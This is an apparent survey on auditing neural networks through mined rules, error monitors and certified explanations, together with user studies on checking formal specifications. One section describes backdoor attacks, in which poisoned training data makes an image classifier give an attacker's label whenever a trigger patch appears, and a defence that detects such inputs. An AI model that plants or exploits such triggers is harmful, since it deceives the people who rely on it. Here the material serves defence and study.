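SelfChecker's results on the tables imply 538 errors for each of the twelve networks trained on bank customers, but ten of those networks made only about 200 each. Swapping can't fix this discrepancy. The 538 may be the number of customers in one class.

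If the recalculation is right, DeepInfer was no better than guessing on the tabular data, and the mined rules did modestly well. Two of the study's four authors had created Prophecy, but the apparent mistake favoured DeepInfer over their own tool.

Prophecy needs enough errors to learn from. The photograph network made few errors on its training data, so the first monitor caught only 186 of the 1,955 test errors. With balanced data, meaning similar numbers of right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 1,423. After recalculation, the tables also show that the monitor works better on less accurate networks. Its mean MCC is 0.40 for the five networks with an accuracy below 60%, which are too inaccurate to deploy, and 0.17 for the other 24.

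### What an auditor gains from a monitor

The balanced monitor flagged 2,934 of the 10,000 photographs, and about half of those alarms were false. If a person reviews every flagged photograph, the network's error rate on the rest is 7.5%, compared with 19.6% on the full set. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the rules to get this improvement. With SelfChecker, the error rate on the unflagged photographs is 8.3%, but the reviewer has only 1,451 photographs to check, about half as many.

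This comparison shows the weak point in the argument that rules can help without being read. A rule that nobody reads has to be compared with every other detector, including those that don't use rules. Prophecy used much less memory than SelfChecker, which may matter on a small device. But Pinconschi and colleagues left the network's own confidence out of the comparison because earlier studies had found it unreliable. As with CLIP, an auditor should still check whether the monitor works better than the network's confidence.

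The measured error rates also don't guarantee how a monitor will perform on other data. Pinconschi and colleagues note that such monitors apply mainly to inputs that resemble the training data. A monitor tested on clear photographs may fail on foggy ones, where it is most likely to be needed. An auditor should measure missed errors and false alarms on data from the setting where the network will be used, and repeat the measurement when conditions change.

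### Catching poisoned inputs

Monitors can also look for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label when an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they don't contain the trigger.

*AntidoteRT* (2022) describes a defence that mines neuron patterns from clean and poisoned images. It flags a new image that matches a pattern for poisoned images and uses other patterns to help guess the correct label. The paper reports that the defence detects two types of attack better than existing defences do. One of those, NeuralCleanse, did worse even when given the true trigger. Repairing the image worked against simple backdoors but failed against DFST, a more complex attack, where guessing the label from patterns worked better.

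The mined patterns have a clear purpose here, and an operator can act on an alarm without knowing which neurons caused it. But unlike NeuralCleanse and STRIP, another defence, the method needs a small set of poisoned images. Someone who has already discovered an attack can collect these and protect a network that is still in use, but an auditor who only suspects a backdoor can't use the method because they have no such images.

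## Certified explanations too long to read

The explanation of a single decision has to be readable, unlike a monitor's rules, because its purpose is to tell a person why the network gave that answer. A sufficient explanation lists features that guarantee the decision. In the aircraft rule, for example, the distance and the two angles guaranteed it whatever the speed. For a photograph the features would be pixels, and a list of pixels tells a reader very little. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) therefore built sufficient explanations from parts of images that people might recognize. They used a type of network that researchers often call interpretable by design.

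### How a prototype network explains a decision

These networks compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the training procedure selected as typical. In ProtoPNet, the original design, an encoder turns the image into a grid of locations and describes each one with a list of numbers. The network measures how similar each location is to each prototype, and a prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any location. The final layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the activations. The explanation shows the user a fixed number of the prototypes with the highest activations.

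An invented example shows why this display can mislead. A network with five prototypes has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 for emperor and 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 for royal, so the answer is "royal". If the display has room for one prototype, the user sees the royal beak. A second image has activations of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, with the rest unchanged. The emperor score rises to 137 while the royal score stays at 115, so the answer changes to "emperor", but the user sees the same explanation.

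In this example, adding one more prototype to the explanation guarantees the prediction. If the explanation also fixes the neck patch at 3, and the two displayed prototypes are the highest, no other activation can exceed 3. The worst case for "royal" then has the emperor beak and the black back at 3 and the crest at 0. Even then, emperor scores 81 and royal scores 95, so the prediction is always "royal". But the neck patch is evidence for the wrong species. It belongs in the explanation only because its activation limits the others, which most people would not consider a reason.

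### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues automate this check. For each rival class, their program sets every free activation to the allowed value that is worst for the predicted class, then compares the two classes' scores. It adds prototypes in order of activation until the predicted class outscores every rival. Because the final layer is linear, this needs no verifier.

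A second method fixes the distances between pairs of one location and one prototype. By the triangle inequality, a location very close to prototype A can't also be close to prototype B if A and B are far apart, so each fixed distance limits many others. Once the proof succeeds, the program tries to remove pairs one at a time. A third method, based on intersecting spheres, exceeded the two-day limit on some of the larger images.

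The researchers trained one network for each of seven datasets, with accuracies from 62% to 98%. Except on CIFAR-10, they computed the pair explanations for only five images per class. The average sizes were:

| Dataset | Prototypes, right answers | Prototypes, wrong answers | Pairs, right answers | Pairs, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
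| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,634 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

The explanations average 10,653 pairs for birds, 5,072 for cars and 3,755 for pets, counting both right and wrong answers. Most of these pairs come from the network's mistakes. About one in ten of the sampled birds was misclassified, and those birds account for 94% of the total length of the bird explanations. Explanations of correct answers typically need hundreds of components, which is still far too many to read. Correctly classified cars are an exception, because their explanations average 12 prototypes and would fit on a page.

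The average number of prototypes can't show that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are misleading. Soria and colleagues draw that conclusion because the average exceeds ten on every dataset except MNIST, but with a mean of 12.3, many of the cars may need fewer than ten. A failed check also doesn't prove that a misleading case exists, because the program allows combinations of activations that perhaps no image can produce. The sizes in the table are therefore upper limits, and a more exact check might find shorter explanations.

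The researchers accept that explanations of this size are "arguably not human-interpretable". They regard this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a limitation of their method, but it is probably some of each.

### Size as a warning sign

On every dataset where the network made mistakes in the sample, wrong answers needed longer explanations than right ones. A program can measure an explanation's length without knowing the correct label, so it could flag the new images with the longest explanations for an auditor, who wouldn't need to read the explanations. Soria and colleagues suggest length as a possible measure of the network's uncertainty and cite work by Wu and colleagues that uses it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

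The bird results look almost too good, because they imply that explanation size separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly. With 2,000 prototypes and 49 locations, there are 98,000 possible pairs, so an average of 98,000 for misclassified birds means that every one in the sample reached the maximum. The correctly classified birds averaged 671, so at most 0.7% of them can have reached it.

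But 98,000 is unlikely to be a minimal size. When a prototype counts towards the predicted species, its best-matching location already determines the lowest value its activation can have, so the program should be able to remove its pairs with the other 48 locations. The removal step probably did not finish on these images. The figure may still reflect a real difference between right and wrong answers, but somebody should reproduce it before an auditor relies on it.

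As with run-time monitors, the network's own confidence might detect errors just as well as explanation size does. When two classes have nearly equal scores, letting the activations vary a little is enough to reverse the answer, so the explanation has to fix more of them. Size may therefore mostly measure the gap between the top two scores. The published averages don't show whether size detects errors that this gap misses.

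### Why a guarantee makes an explanation longer

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the standard definition: a set of features S is sufficient for the decision on an input v if every input x that agrees with v on S gets the same output. Explanations get long because the output must stay the same for every combination of values the omitted features can take, and a single exception means the explanation needs another feature.

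Most of these combinations are unrealistic. If an explanation of a bird photograph leaves out the background, the network's answer has to stay the same even when the background is random noise or the head of another species. The penguin proof similarly had to allow for a bird with the beaks of both species. A long explanation may therefore reveal more about how the network responds to unrealistic images than about how it responds to real photographs of birds.

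### Ranges and probabilities

The survey has a small example that shows what two of the remedies do. A model has three inputs, where x1 and x2 can be 0 or 1 and x3 can be 0, 1 or 2. Its outputs on the twelve possible inputs are:

| | x3 = 0 | x3 = 1 | x3 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 0 | 9/2 | 0 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0 | 9/4 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

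Suppose we want to explain why the input (0, 1, 0) gives exactly 0. Fixing only x1 = 0 or only x3 = 0 isn't enough, because the other variable could be 1. Fixing both guarantees an output of 0, and the resulting rule covers two of the twelve inputs.

The first remedy replaces single values with ranges. The rule "x1 = 0 and x3 is 0 or 2" is also true, and it covers all four inputs with output 0. (The survey prints the output of both rules as 1/2, but its text has 0.) Recall for this output rises from 50% to 100%, with no loss of certainty. According to Marques-Silva, finding such a rule has no higher computational complexity than finding an ordinary sufficient explanation.

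However, the rule still uses two features, and one of its conditions is longer than before. Ranges make a rule apply to more inputs but don't reduce the number of conditions to read. Widening one feature's range may also limit how far another's can be widened, so two tools could return different rules for the same decision.

Probabilistic explanations reduce the number of features because they require only that the output stay the same with high enough probability when the omitted features vary at random. In the example, x1 = 0 alone gives output 0 on four of six inputs (67%), so one feature is enough if the auditor accepts that level.

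The auditor gives up certainty, and the percentage depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. The 67% was calculated with all inputs equally likely. If x3 were 1 in 90% of real cases, the explanation would hold only 10% of the time. For the aircraft network, a rule that guarantees "clear of conflict" in 99% of cases would give little assurance of safety if the remaining 1% were the head-on encounters.

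Probabilistic explanations are also hard to find. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) reviews results showing that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can reliably come even close to the smallest one for neural networks.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

If unrealistic inputs make explanations long, one remedy is to exclude them by considering only inputs within a small distance of the original. Marques-Silva reports that this lets researchers use existing robustness tools and has made it feasible to explain larger networks. But the guarantee then has the same poor coverage as the neighbourhood proofs on MNIST.

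Another way to shorten an explanation is to state which inputs are impossible. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. To explain why a man gets 0, an ordinary sufficient explanation needs both "male" and "not pregnant", because a pregnant man would get 1. Once we rule out pregnant men, "male" is enough.

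With this remedy, an explanation can mention a feature that the classifier never uses, which matters to an auditor. Suppose the classifier uses only gender and outputs 1 for women. For a pregnant woman, "pregnant" is now a sufficient explanation that is both true and short, since every pregnant person is a woman.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this problem by selecting for coverage. They discard an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. "Woman" applies to more people than "pregnant", so only "woman" remains. In one of their constructions, a classifier copies one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 20 other features, a case where all features are 1 has 184,757 minimal explanations. Selecting for coverage leaves only one, the feature that the classifier copies.

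Choosing explanations by coverage can reduce their number without making them shorter. Suppose a network requires a school certificate and a degree, and everyone with a doctorate has both. The explanation with those two conditions covers more people than the single condition "has a doctorate", so it is chosen even though it is longer. If two features always have the same value, coverage doesn't show which one the network uses.

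These explanations are harder to compute than ordinary sufficient ones. Somebody also has to write the constraints, which is feasible for a table of personal data but not for photographs.

Cooper and Amgoud also consider checking only a sample of real inputs, which is fast and needs no knowledge of the network's internals. This validates explanations on the sample but does not prove them, and explanations of different decisions can conflict. For example, a classifier might label a mouse a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations can both hold throughout a sample that lacks a platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs.

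### A few features for the whole network

Koriche and Bounia fix the length of an explanation in advance. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables, and they look for the best set of one to five features to describe the whole network. A set's error is the probability that the network gives different labels to a randomly drawn input and a second input drawn at random from those that match it on the chosen features.

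They tested this on nine tabular datasets with 8 to 20 features, after reducing every feature to a yes/no test. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Results for five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Best three features | Error with three | Error with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | clump thickness above 4, cell shape uniformity above 1, bland chromatin above 3 | 0.139 | 0.080 |
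| Tic-tac-toe | X at top left, in the centre and at bottom left | 0.326 | 0.249 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | age above 31, more than two prior offences, age under 25 | 0.138 | 0.110 |
| Mushrooms | no odour, broad gills, smooth stalk above the ring | 0.235 | 0.183 |
| Credit | no checking account, duration above 18, savings below 100 | 0.247 | 0.217 |

These sets are easy to read, but they only identify which tests matter on average. Unlike rules, they don't give the network's answer for any outcome of those tests. To predict the answer, a reader also needs a table with eight rows for three features, or 32 rows for five.

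The error figure can be converted into how often a reader would mispredict the network. If a share p of the inputs in one row gets label 1, two random inputs from that row get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). A reader who always guesses the more common label is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. For COMPAS, an error of 0.138 therefore means a reader with the complete eight-row table would mispredict the network between 7% and 14% of the time. For tic-tac-toe, the range is 21% to 33%.

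The problem of unrealistic inputs also recurs with COMPAS. The method draws each feature independently, so two of the eight rows describe people who are both over 31 and under 25. These impossible rows affect the error and could affect which features the method selects.

The method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a simple method that adds one feature at a time. The simple method failed badly on artificial problems where features matter only in combination, but it was nearly as good on the real datasets. With five features on the credit data, its error was 0.221, against 0.217 for the first method, and it took a fraction of a second instead of 41 minutes.

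The theoretical guarantee adds little to these measurements. The guaranteed error is within 0.35 of the best possible, on a scale that ends at 0.5, and the experiments used a hundredth of the samples the theorem requires.

### Does a theorem rule out short explanations?

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue that long explanations are unavoidable. They prove that four things can't all occur together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation short enough for people to understand, and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output as precisely as desired.

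For an input x and a correct output y, their inequality says roughly that

surprise + explanation length ≥ complexity of y given x.

All three quantities are in bits. The full version also includes a constant and a small logarithmic term. The surprise is −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to y. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

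As in data compression, anyone with the explanation can compute the network's probabilities and use them to encode y in about as many bits as the surprise. The explanation and the encoded y together amount to a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

The bird explanations are long because they guarantee the same answer for a whole region of images. The inequality doesn't account for their length. Naming one of 200 species takes fewer than eight bits, so the complexity of the output is tiny and a very short explanation would satisfy the bound.

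The bound is weak for a single reply, even from a chatbot. A reply's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can just store the text and print it. If the network always gives the same reply to a prompt, "the output is the following text" is a completely faithful explanation for that prompt, but it only restates the output.

The argument is stronger if we treat a large collection of questions as one input and all the answers as one output. A network that correctly answers a million unrelated factual questions must contain those facts in some form, and so must any completely faithful explanation of it. The conclusion is then convincing, though not very surprising.

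Suzuki and Wang also consider using the network's weights as the explanation. The weights are completely faithful, but seven billion of them at eight bits each take up 56 billion bits. By their estimate of reading speed, a person reading without breaks could read about four billion bits a year, so reading all the weights would take 14 years. In reply to the objection that a long explanation might be regular and therefore understandable, they argue that a short program could generate any regular explanation, and that program would be the short explanation that the theorem excludes.

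This reply doesn't cover long, well-organized texts. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia to a page, but people use one every day by looking up the entry they need. An explanation has to be short for people to read all of it, but they can use a long one to answer a single question.

The theorem also doesn't rule out mined properties, because a rule can be exactly true without being complete. For example, "If A is on and B is off, the label is 1" leaves out much of the toy network's behaviour but is always right about the cases it covers. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for an application. Their statement that explanations will remain unfaithful is misleading if it suggests that explanations must contain errors.

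### Letting a machine read the long version

If people can't read a certified explanation, a program could check, summarize or search it for them. Checking is the easiest of the three. To check a bird explanation, a computer compares the predicted species with 199 rivals, which takes fewer than half a million multiplications. An auditor could therefore confirm the guarantee without trusting the developer's software. For most networks, checking is harder than in this example. According to Marques-Silva, the initial work on certifying explanations covered only monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input never lowers the output. Even when a check confirms that an explanation is valid, it doesn't tell the auditor what the explanation means.

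A summary of a certified explanation has no guarantee unless the verifier proves it too. ProtoPNet's display of the top ten prototypes is an unproven summary, and the penguin example shows how it can fail. A language model could write a more readable summary, but the proof for the 217 prototypes behind a typical correct answer would not cover its sentences.

Searching a long explanation seems more useful than reading it. An auditor who wants to know whether the background of a photograph affects the decision could search the explanation for background locations. But one search can't settle the question, because a decision can have many minimal explanations, and the background could be missing from one and present in another.

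Auditors do better to ask a verifier directly whether a feature is relevant or necessary to a decision than to read a long explanation. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if at least one minimal sufficient explanation contains it, and necessary if all of them do. The auditor reads only the question and a one-word answer, while the long proof stays in the computer, as the 48 conditions do in the aircraft proofs.

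"Not relevant" is a stronger result than "relevant" because it takes every possible value of the other features into account. A "relevant" answer may depend entirely on an image that no camera would produce, so the auditor should ask to see that image before drawing a conclusion from the answer.

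## Experiments in which people checked formal rules

The number of conditions in a rule doesn't show what a person can do after reading it. None of the mining studies described so far measured how well a group of people performed when given mined rules, and there may be no published experiment that did. The closest is the experts' informal confirmation of the aircraft rules.

Researchers have tested people on other kinds of formal rules, though even this is rare. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret such rules. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and no paper among the 25 tested it on anyone except its own authors.

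### Judging whether a rule keeps a robot safe

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds two main operators to "and", "or" and "not". G ("globally") means a condition holds throughout a period, and F ("finally") means it holds at least once during it. One example from the literature means roughly that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

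The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each saw a small grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which didn't move. A specification in STL limited the plans that the blue team could follow, and participants had to decide whether it guaranteed a win. They had three possible answers, each of which has a counterpart in mined rules:

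| Answer | Meaning in the game | Counterpart for a proved mined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | every permitted plan wins | the network's output is right for every input the rule covers |
| Invalid, can lose | at least one permitted plan loses | the output is wrong for some inputs the rule covers |
| Invalid, no plan | no plan satisfies the specification | no input satisfies the precondition, so the rule is vacuous |

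Each participant judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer, on top of a fixed payment. They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so participants had learned something from the specifications. But half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

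Participants judged a specification valid more often than not, even when it allowed the blue team to lose. The effect was large both for valid specifications (0.82 standard deviations) and for invalid ones (1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a valid specification has to rule out every losing plan.

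An auditor reading a mined rule could easily make the same mistake. The aircraft box where the advice is "clear of conflict" even for a head-on intruder contains mostly harmless encounters, so a reader who pictures a harmless one will probably approve the rule.

### Training, notation and length

People who were more familiar with formal methods did only slightly better. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. The 13 participants who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An audit team therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which judgements to recheck. More educated participants also did better in the main analysis, but the follow-up correlation between education and score was not significant.

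Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Participants preferred the English text, which suggests that preference is a poor guide to which format works. The result for decision trees matters for mined rules because Prophecy's rules come from decision trees, which researchers often describe as inherently readable.

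Specifications with more symbols or deeper nesting weren't significantly harder to check either. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues think other difficulties may have hidden the effect of length. So the result isn't evidence that people could check a pattern of 480 neurons.

### Making people show their work

The poor results might have come from careless reading. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples, which teachers call active learning. The 55 participants played a similar game in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to the red players.

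One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups had to draw three permitted routes on which the robot won before answering "valid", or one on which it lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | People | Gave up | Accuracy of the others | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
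| Draw routes, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

(Four more people thought aloud during the task, and the researchers analysed them separately.)

All three groups scored above the chance level of 50%, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent and did not clearly improve their accuracy.

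However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. From the published averages and spreads, the 95% margin on the five-point difference between the feedback group and the answer-only group is about 11 points in either direction, so feedback could have changed accuracy by anything from a 6-point drop to a 16-point gain. The scoring also worked slightly against the feedback group, because its members could give up on a question and guess, and the researchers counted all such guesses as wrong. This happened on 8 of 160 questions.

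Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but part of the gap comes from having two possible answers instead of three. If people knew the answer to some questions and guessed evenly on the rest, they knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The 2024 accuracy figure also leaves out people who gave up.

The drawn routes suggest that people had two difficulties. Many participants misread the specification, since 34% of the routes drawn without feedback broke it. But for invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed the specification. These participants understood the rule well enough to draw permitted routes that won, but failed to find a permitted route that lost. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way it could succeed.

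The bias towards accepting specifications did not reappear in 2024, when a specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. Siu and colleagues had found signs of the bias in data from an earlier experiment too, so it is probably real, but it seems to depend on the task. Even without the bias, a reader who is 65% accurate on both valid and faulty specifications will approve about a third of the faulty ones.

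### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

In both of these experiments, people had to find the failure themselves. A verifier can often do this for them by returning a counterexample. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) examined whether engineers at Bosch could use such counterexamples.

They first surveyed 41 engineers with some experience of formal methods. Of the 30 who gave an opinion, 24 said it was hard to check that detailed requirements for a system's parts were consistent with those for the whole. But most of the 41 thought formal methods were usable in real development.

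Thirteen engineers then took two tests. In the first, they saw the raw output of a model checker, a program that compares a model of a system with its specification. The output was a long formula and a list of states leading to the failure. In the second, a tool built by the researchers added an explanation. It named the conflicting requirements in nearly ordinary English, marked the state where the system went wrong, and gave the value a variable should have had there.

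| Task | Correct with raw output | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identify the inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Give the reason for the inconsistency | 4 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Propose a fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The counts for reasons and fixes include only engineers who had identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications. Those two tasks are more informative than the identification task, because the explanation named the inconsistent specifications. The researchers had also highlighted the relevant specification in the raw output to make the comparison fairer.

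The study had no control group, and everyone saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The two tests also used different systems, an airbag and an electronic power steering system. The engineers found the power steering harder, which should have made the explanation seem less helpful.

With 13 people, chance is also hard to rule out. Even if nobody did worse in the second test, the rise from 4 to 9 correct fixes would not be statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The rise from 4 to 11 correct reasons would be significant under the same favourable assumption (p = 0.02).

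All 13 engineers agreed that the explanation helped them understand inconsistencies, but they knew that the researchers had built the tool. Only four of the nine who gave a view said they would use it in their own project. The reason most engineers gave was that the new approach did not fit with existing tools and processes.

The Bosch results suggest that people may do better when they are given a specific failure and its explanation than when they have to search for a failure themselves. A verifier can supply such failures for mined rules only where somebody can write down the correct output, as engineers could for some aircraft encounters.

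### Judging examples instead of formulas

PICK, a more recent tool, shows people examples even when nobody has written down the correct answer. It helps users who have asked a language model for a formal expression and can't tell whether the result is what they meant. Prasad, Austen and colleagues presented it in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* at ECOOP, a programming-languages conference, in 2026.

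PICK starts with several candidate expressions and computes examples that some candidates accept and others reject. The user then accepts or rejects each example, and PICK normally drops a candidate after two judgements against it. For instance, the regular expressions a* and a+ both match strings of the letter a, but only a* matches the empty string. PICK would therefore show the user the empty string, which a person comparing the two might never consider.

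The researchers tested PICK on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and on access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a file or device. They recruited 50 people online for each condition. One group chose from a list of candidates without using the tool. The other two groups judged examples, either with the candidates on screen or without them. The table shows the percentage of people who reached the right result:

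| Problem | Read candidates only | Judge examples, candidates shown | Judge examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples did better on every problem, although the differences for variable names and the technology policy were not significant. Among those who only read the candidates, even experienced people made mistakes. None of the 13 who regularly used regular expressions solved both the problem about strings and the one about dates. The most common wrong answer for strings was an expression that looked right but accepted only strings of even length.

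Part of the improvement on dates may come from a tendency to reject every candidate, which was the right result for that problem because none of the candidates was correct. In the access-control study, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate, even though one was correct. However, this tendency would lower scores on the other six problems, and PICK users did better on those as well.

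Seeing the formal candidates in addition to good examples made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, which is the most interesting result for mined rules. Averaged over the seven problems, accuracy was 64% with the candidates on screen and 69% without them. The groups were too small to exclude a modest effect, and most participants said they would like to see the candidates.

Prasad and colleagues also tested PICK on linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. Participants, who were not required to know the logic, got 56% of the answers right, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. These results are not directly comparable, because the trained people had to write formulas themselves while PICK users only judged examples. Most of PICK's advantage came from one of the three problems.

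The study has other limits. The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the results, the problems were small, and the researchers did not report how long people took. They also compared PICK with plain text, but professionals may have better tools for reading long policies.

### What makes a rule harder to use

The experiments so far reveal little about which features of a rule make it hard. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied those features one at a time. They invented rules about the food and medicine of aliens to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants vegetables when it is sad, with "sad" defined on another line as "weekend and raining". Participants saw the situation, the rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation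 fitted the rules.

The researchers varied three things:

- Length: the rules had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and each output had 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: the rules contained 1 to 5 concepts like "sad", which were either named and defined on separate lines or written out in full wherever they were needed.
- Repetition: the same input condition appeared in more or fewer lines.

Almost every increase in complexity made people slower. Extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. Participants seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept used in the next. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time.

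*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to two more tasks. In one, participants predicted the system's recommendation from the rules. In the other, they decided whether a change in the situation would make a given recommendation right or wrong. The researchers measured accuracy, response time and how hard people found the rules to use. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, and this pattern was consistent across the tasks and across the food and medical settings.

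These results show how well people apply a rule to one given case. They help in judging mined rules because predicting an output from a rule directly tests whether someone understands the model's decisions. But the researchers wrote all the rules by hand, and the longest had only ten lines plus any definitions.

Part of the reason the robot experiments went so badly is that people had to consider every plan that an STL specification permitted in the capture-the-flag game. With an alien's preferences, they had to check only one situation. Siu and colleagues point out that people did better in the earlier experiment on linear temporal logic, where they judged one sequence of events at a time. Those people had training and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is rough. In PICK, people also judge single cases, and a program works out what their answers imply for the candidates.

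### Would people do better or worse with mined rules?

Rules about neurons should be harder to check than the rules in these experiments. The conditions in those rules concerned things every participant could picture, such as a robot's position, a date or the weather. A condition such as "neuron 17 is on" is a new concept in Narayanan and colleagues' sense, but its definition may involve hundreds of pixels. Their participants had at most five new concepts, each defined in one line. A rule with 15 neuron conditions has three times as many, and the reader can't picture an input that satisfies even one of them.

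Reading such a rule also won't reveal its exceptions. Hurley and colleagues' participants could at least draw a route and check whether it worked. But an auditor needs a program to construct an image that satisfies 15 neuron conditions, and the image may look like noise.

In other ways, mined rules should be easier. They contain no time operators, which even trained people misunderstand, according to research that Siu and colleagues describe. A typical mined rule is a list of thresholds joined by "and", with no nesting. A person can apply it to an input just by comparing numbers, and a computer can do this instantly.

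The verifier also does part of the task that the participants failed at. The participants had to work out what the specification guaranteed, but an auditor with a proved rule only has to judge whether the guaranteed output is right.

However, this remaining judgement covers many cases at once. To approve "clear of conflict" for a whole box of encounters, an auditor must be sure that none of them is dangerous. People failed at this kind of search for an exception in the capture-the-flag game, though an aviation expert would have knowledge that the participants lacked.

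The advantages therefore apply mainly to short rules about named inputs, such as the aircraft boxes. For rules about unnamed neurons, not knowing what the neurons represent probably hurts people more than the simpler logic helps them. The accuracies of 45% and 65% can't predict how well people would check either kind of rule, because the tasks differ too much.

PICK suggests a way to use mined rules without requiring people to read them. A program could find real images that satisfy one candidate rule but not another, and show them to an auditor, who would say what they have in common. For the aircraft network, it could show the auditor the most extreme encounters in a box, including the head-on one, and the auditor would judge whether the advice is safe. Prasad and colleagues note that their method needs examples that people can judge easily. People can easily judge aircraft encounters and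 real photographs, but not artificial images full of noise.

### An experiment with mined rules

The aircraft network would be the best place to start because its inputs have names and the original table of advice provides correct answers. Researchers could train several copies of the network and plant faults in some by changing the advice for certain encounters in the training data. They would then mine boxes from all the copies and prove them with a verifier. Half of the selected boxes should contain only correct advice, and the rest should contain mostly correct advice with a few dangerous mistakes.

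Participants would be assigned at random to one of four groups. Everyone could run the network on encounters of their choice, and everyone would have the same amount of time:

| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Network only | nothing else |
| Rules | the proved boxes, with named inputs and units |
| Examples | encounters that a program selects from the same boxes, without the boxes themselves |
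| Rules and examples | both |

Participants would first predict the network's advice for new encounters without access to the network. Some encounters should lie inside the boxes and some outside. If the rules help only inside the boxes, their benefit in practice depends on how many encounters the boxes cover. A rule could do harm if people apply it to encounters just outside its box.

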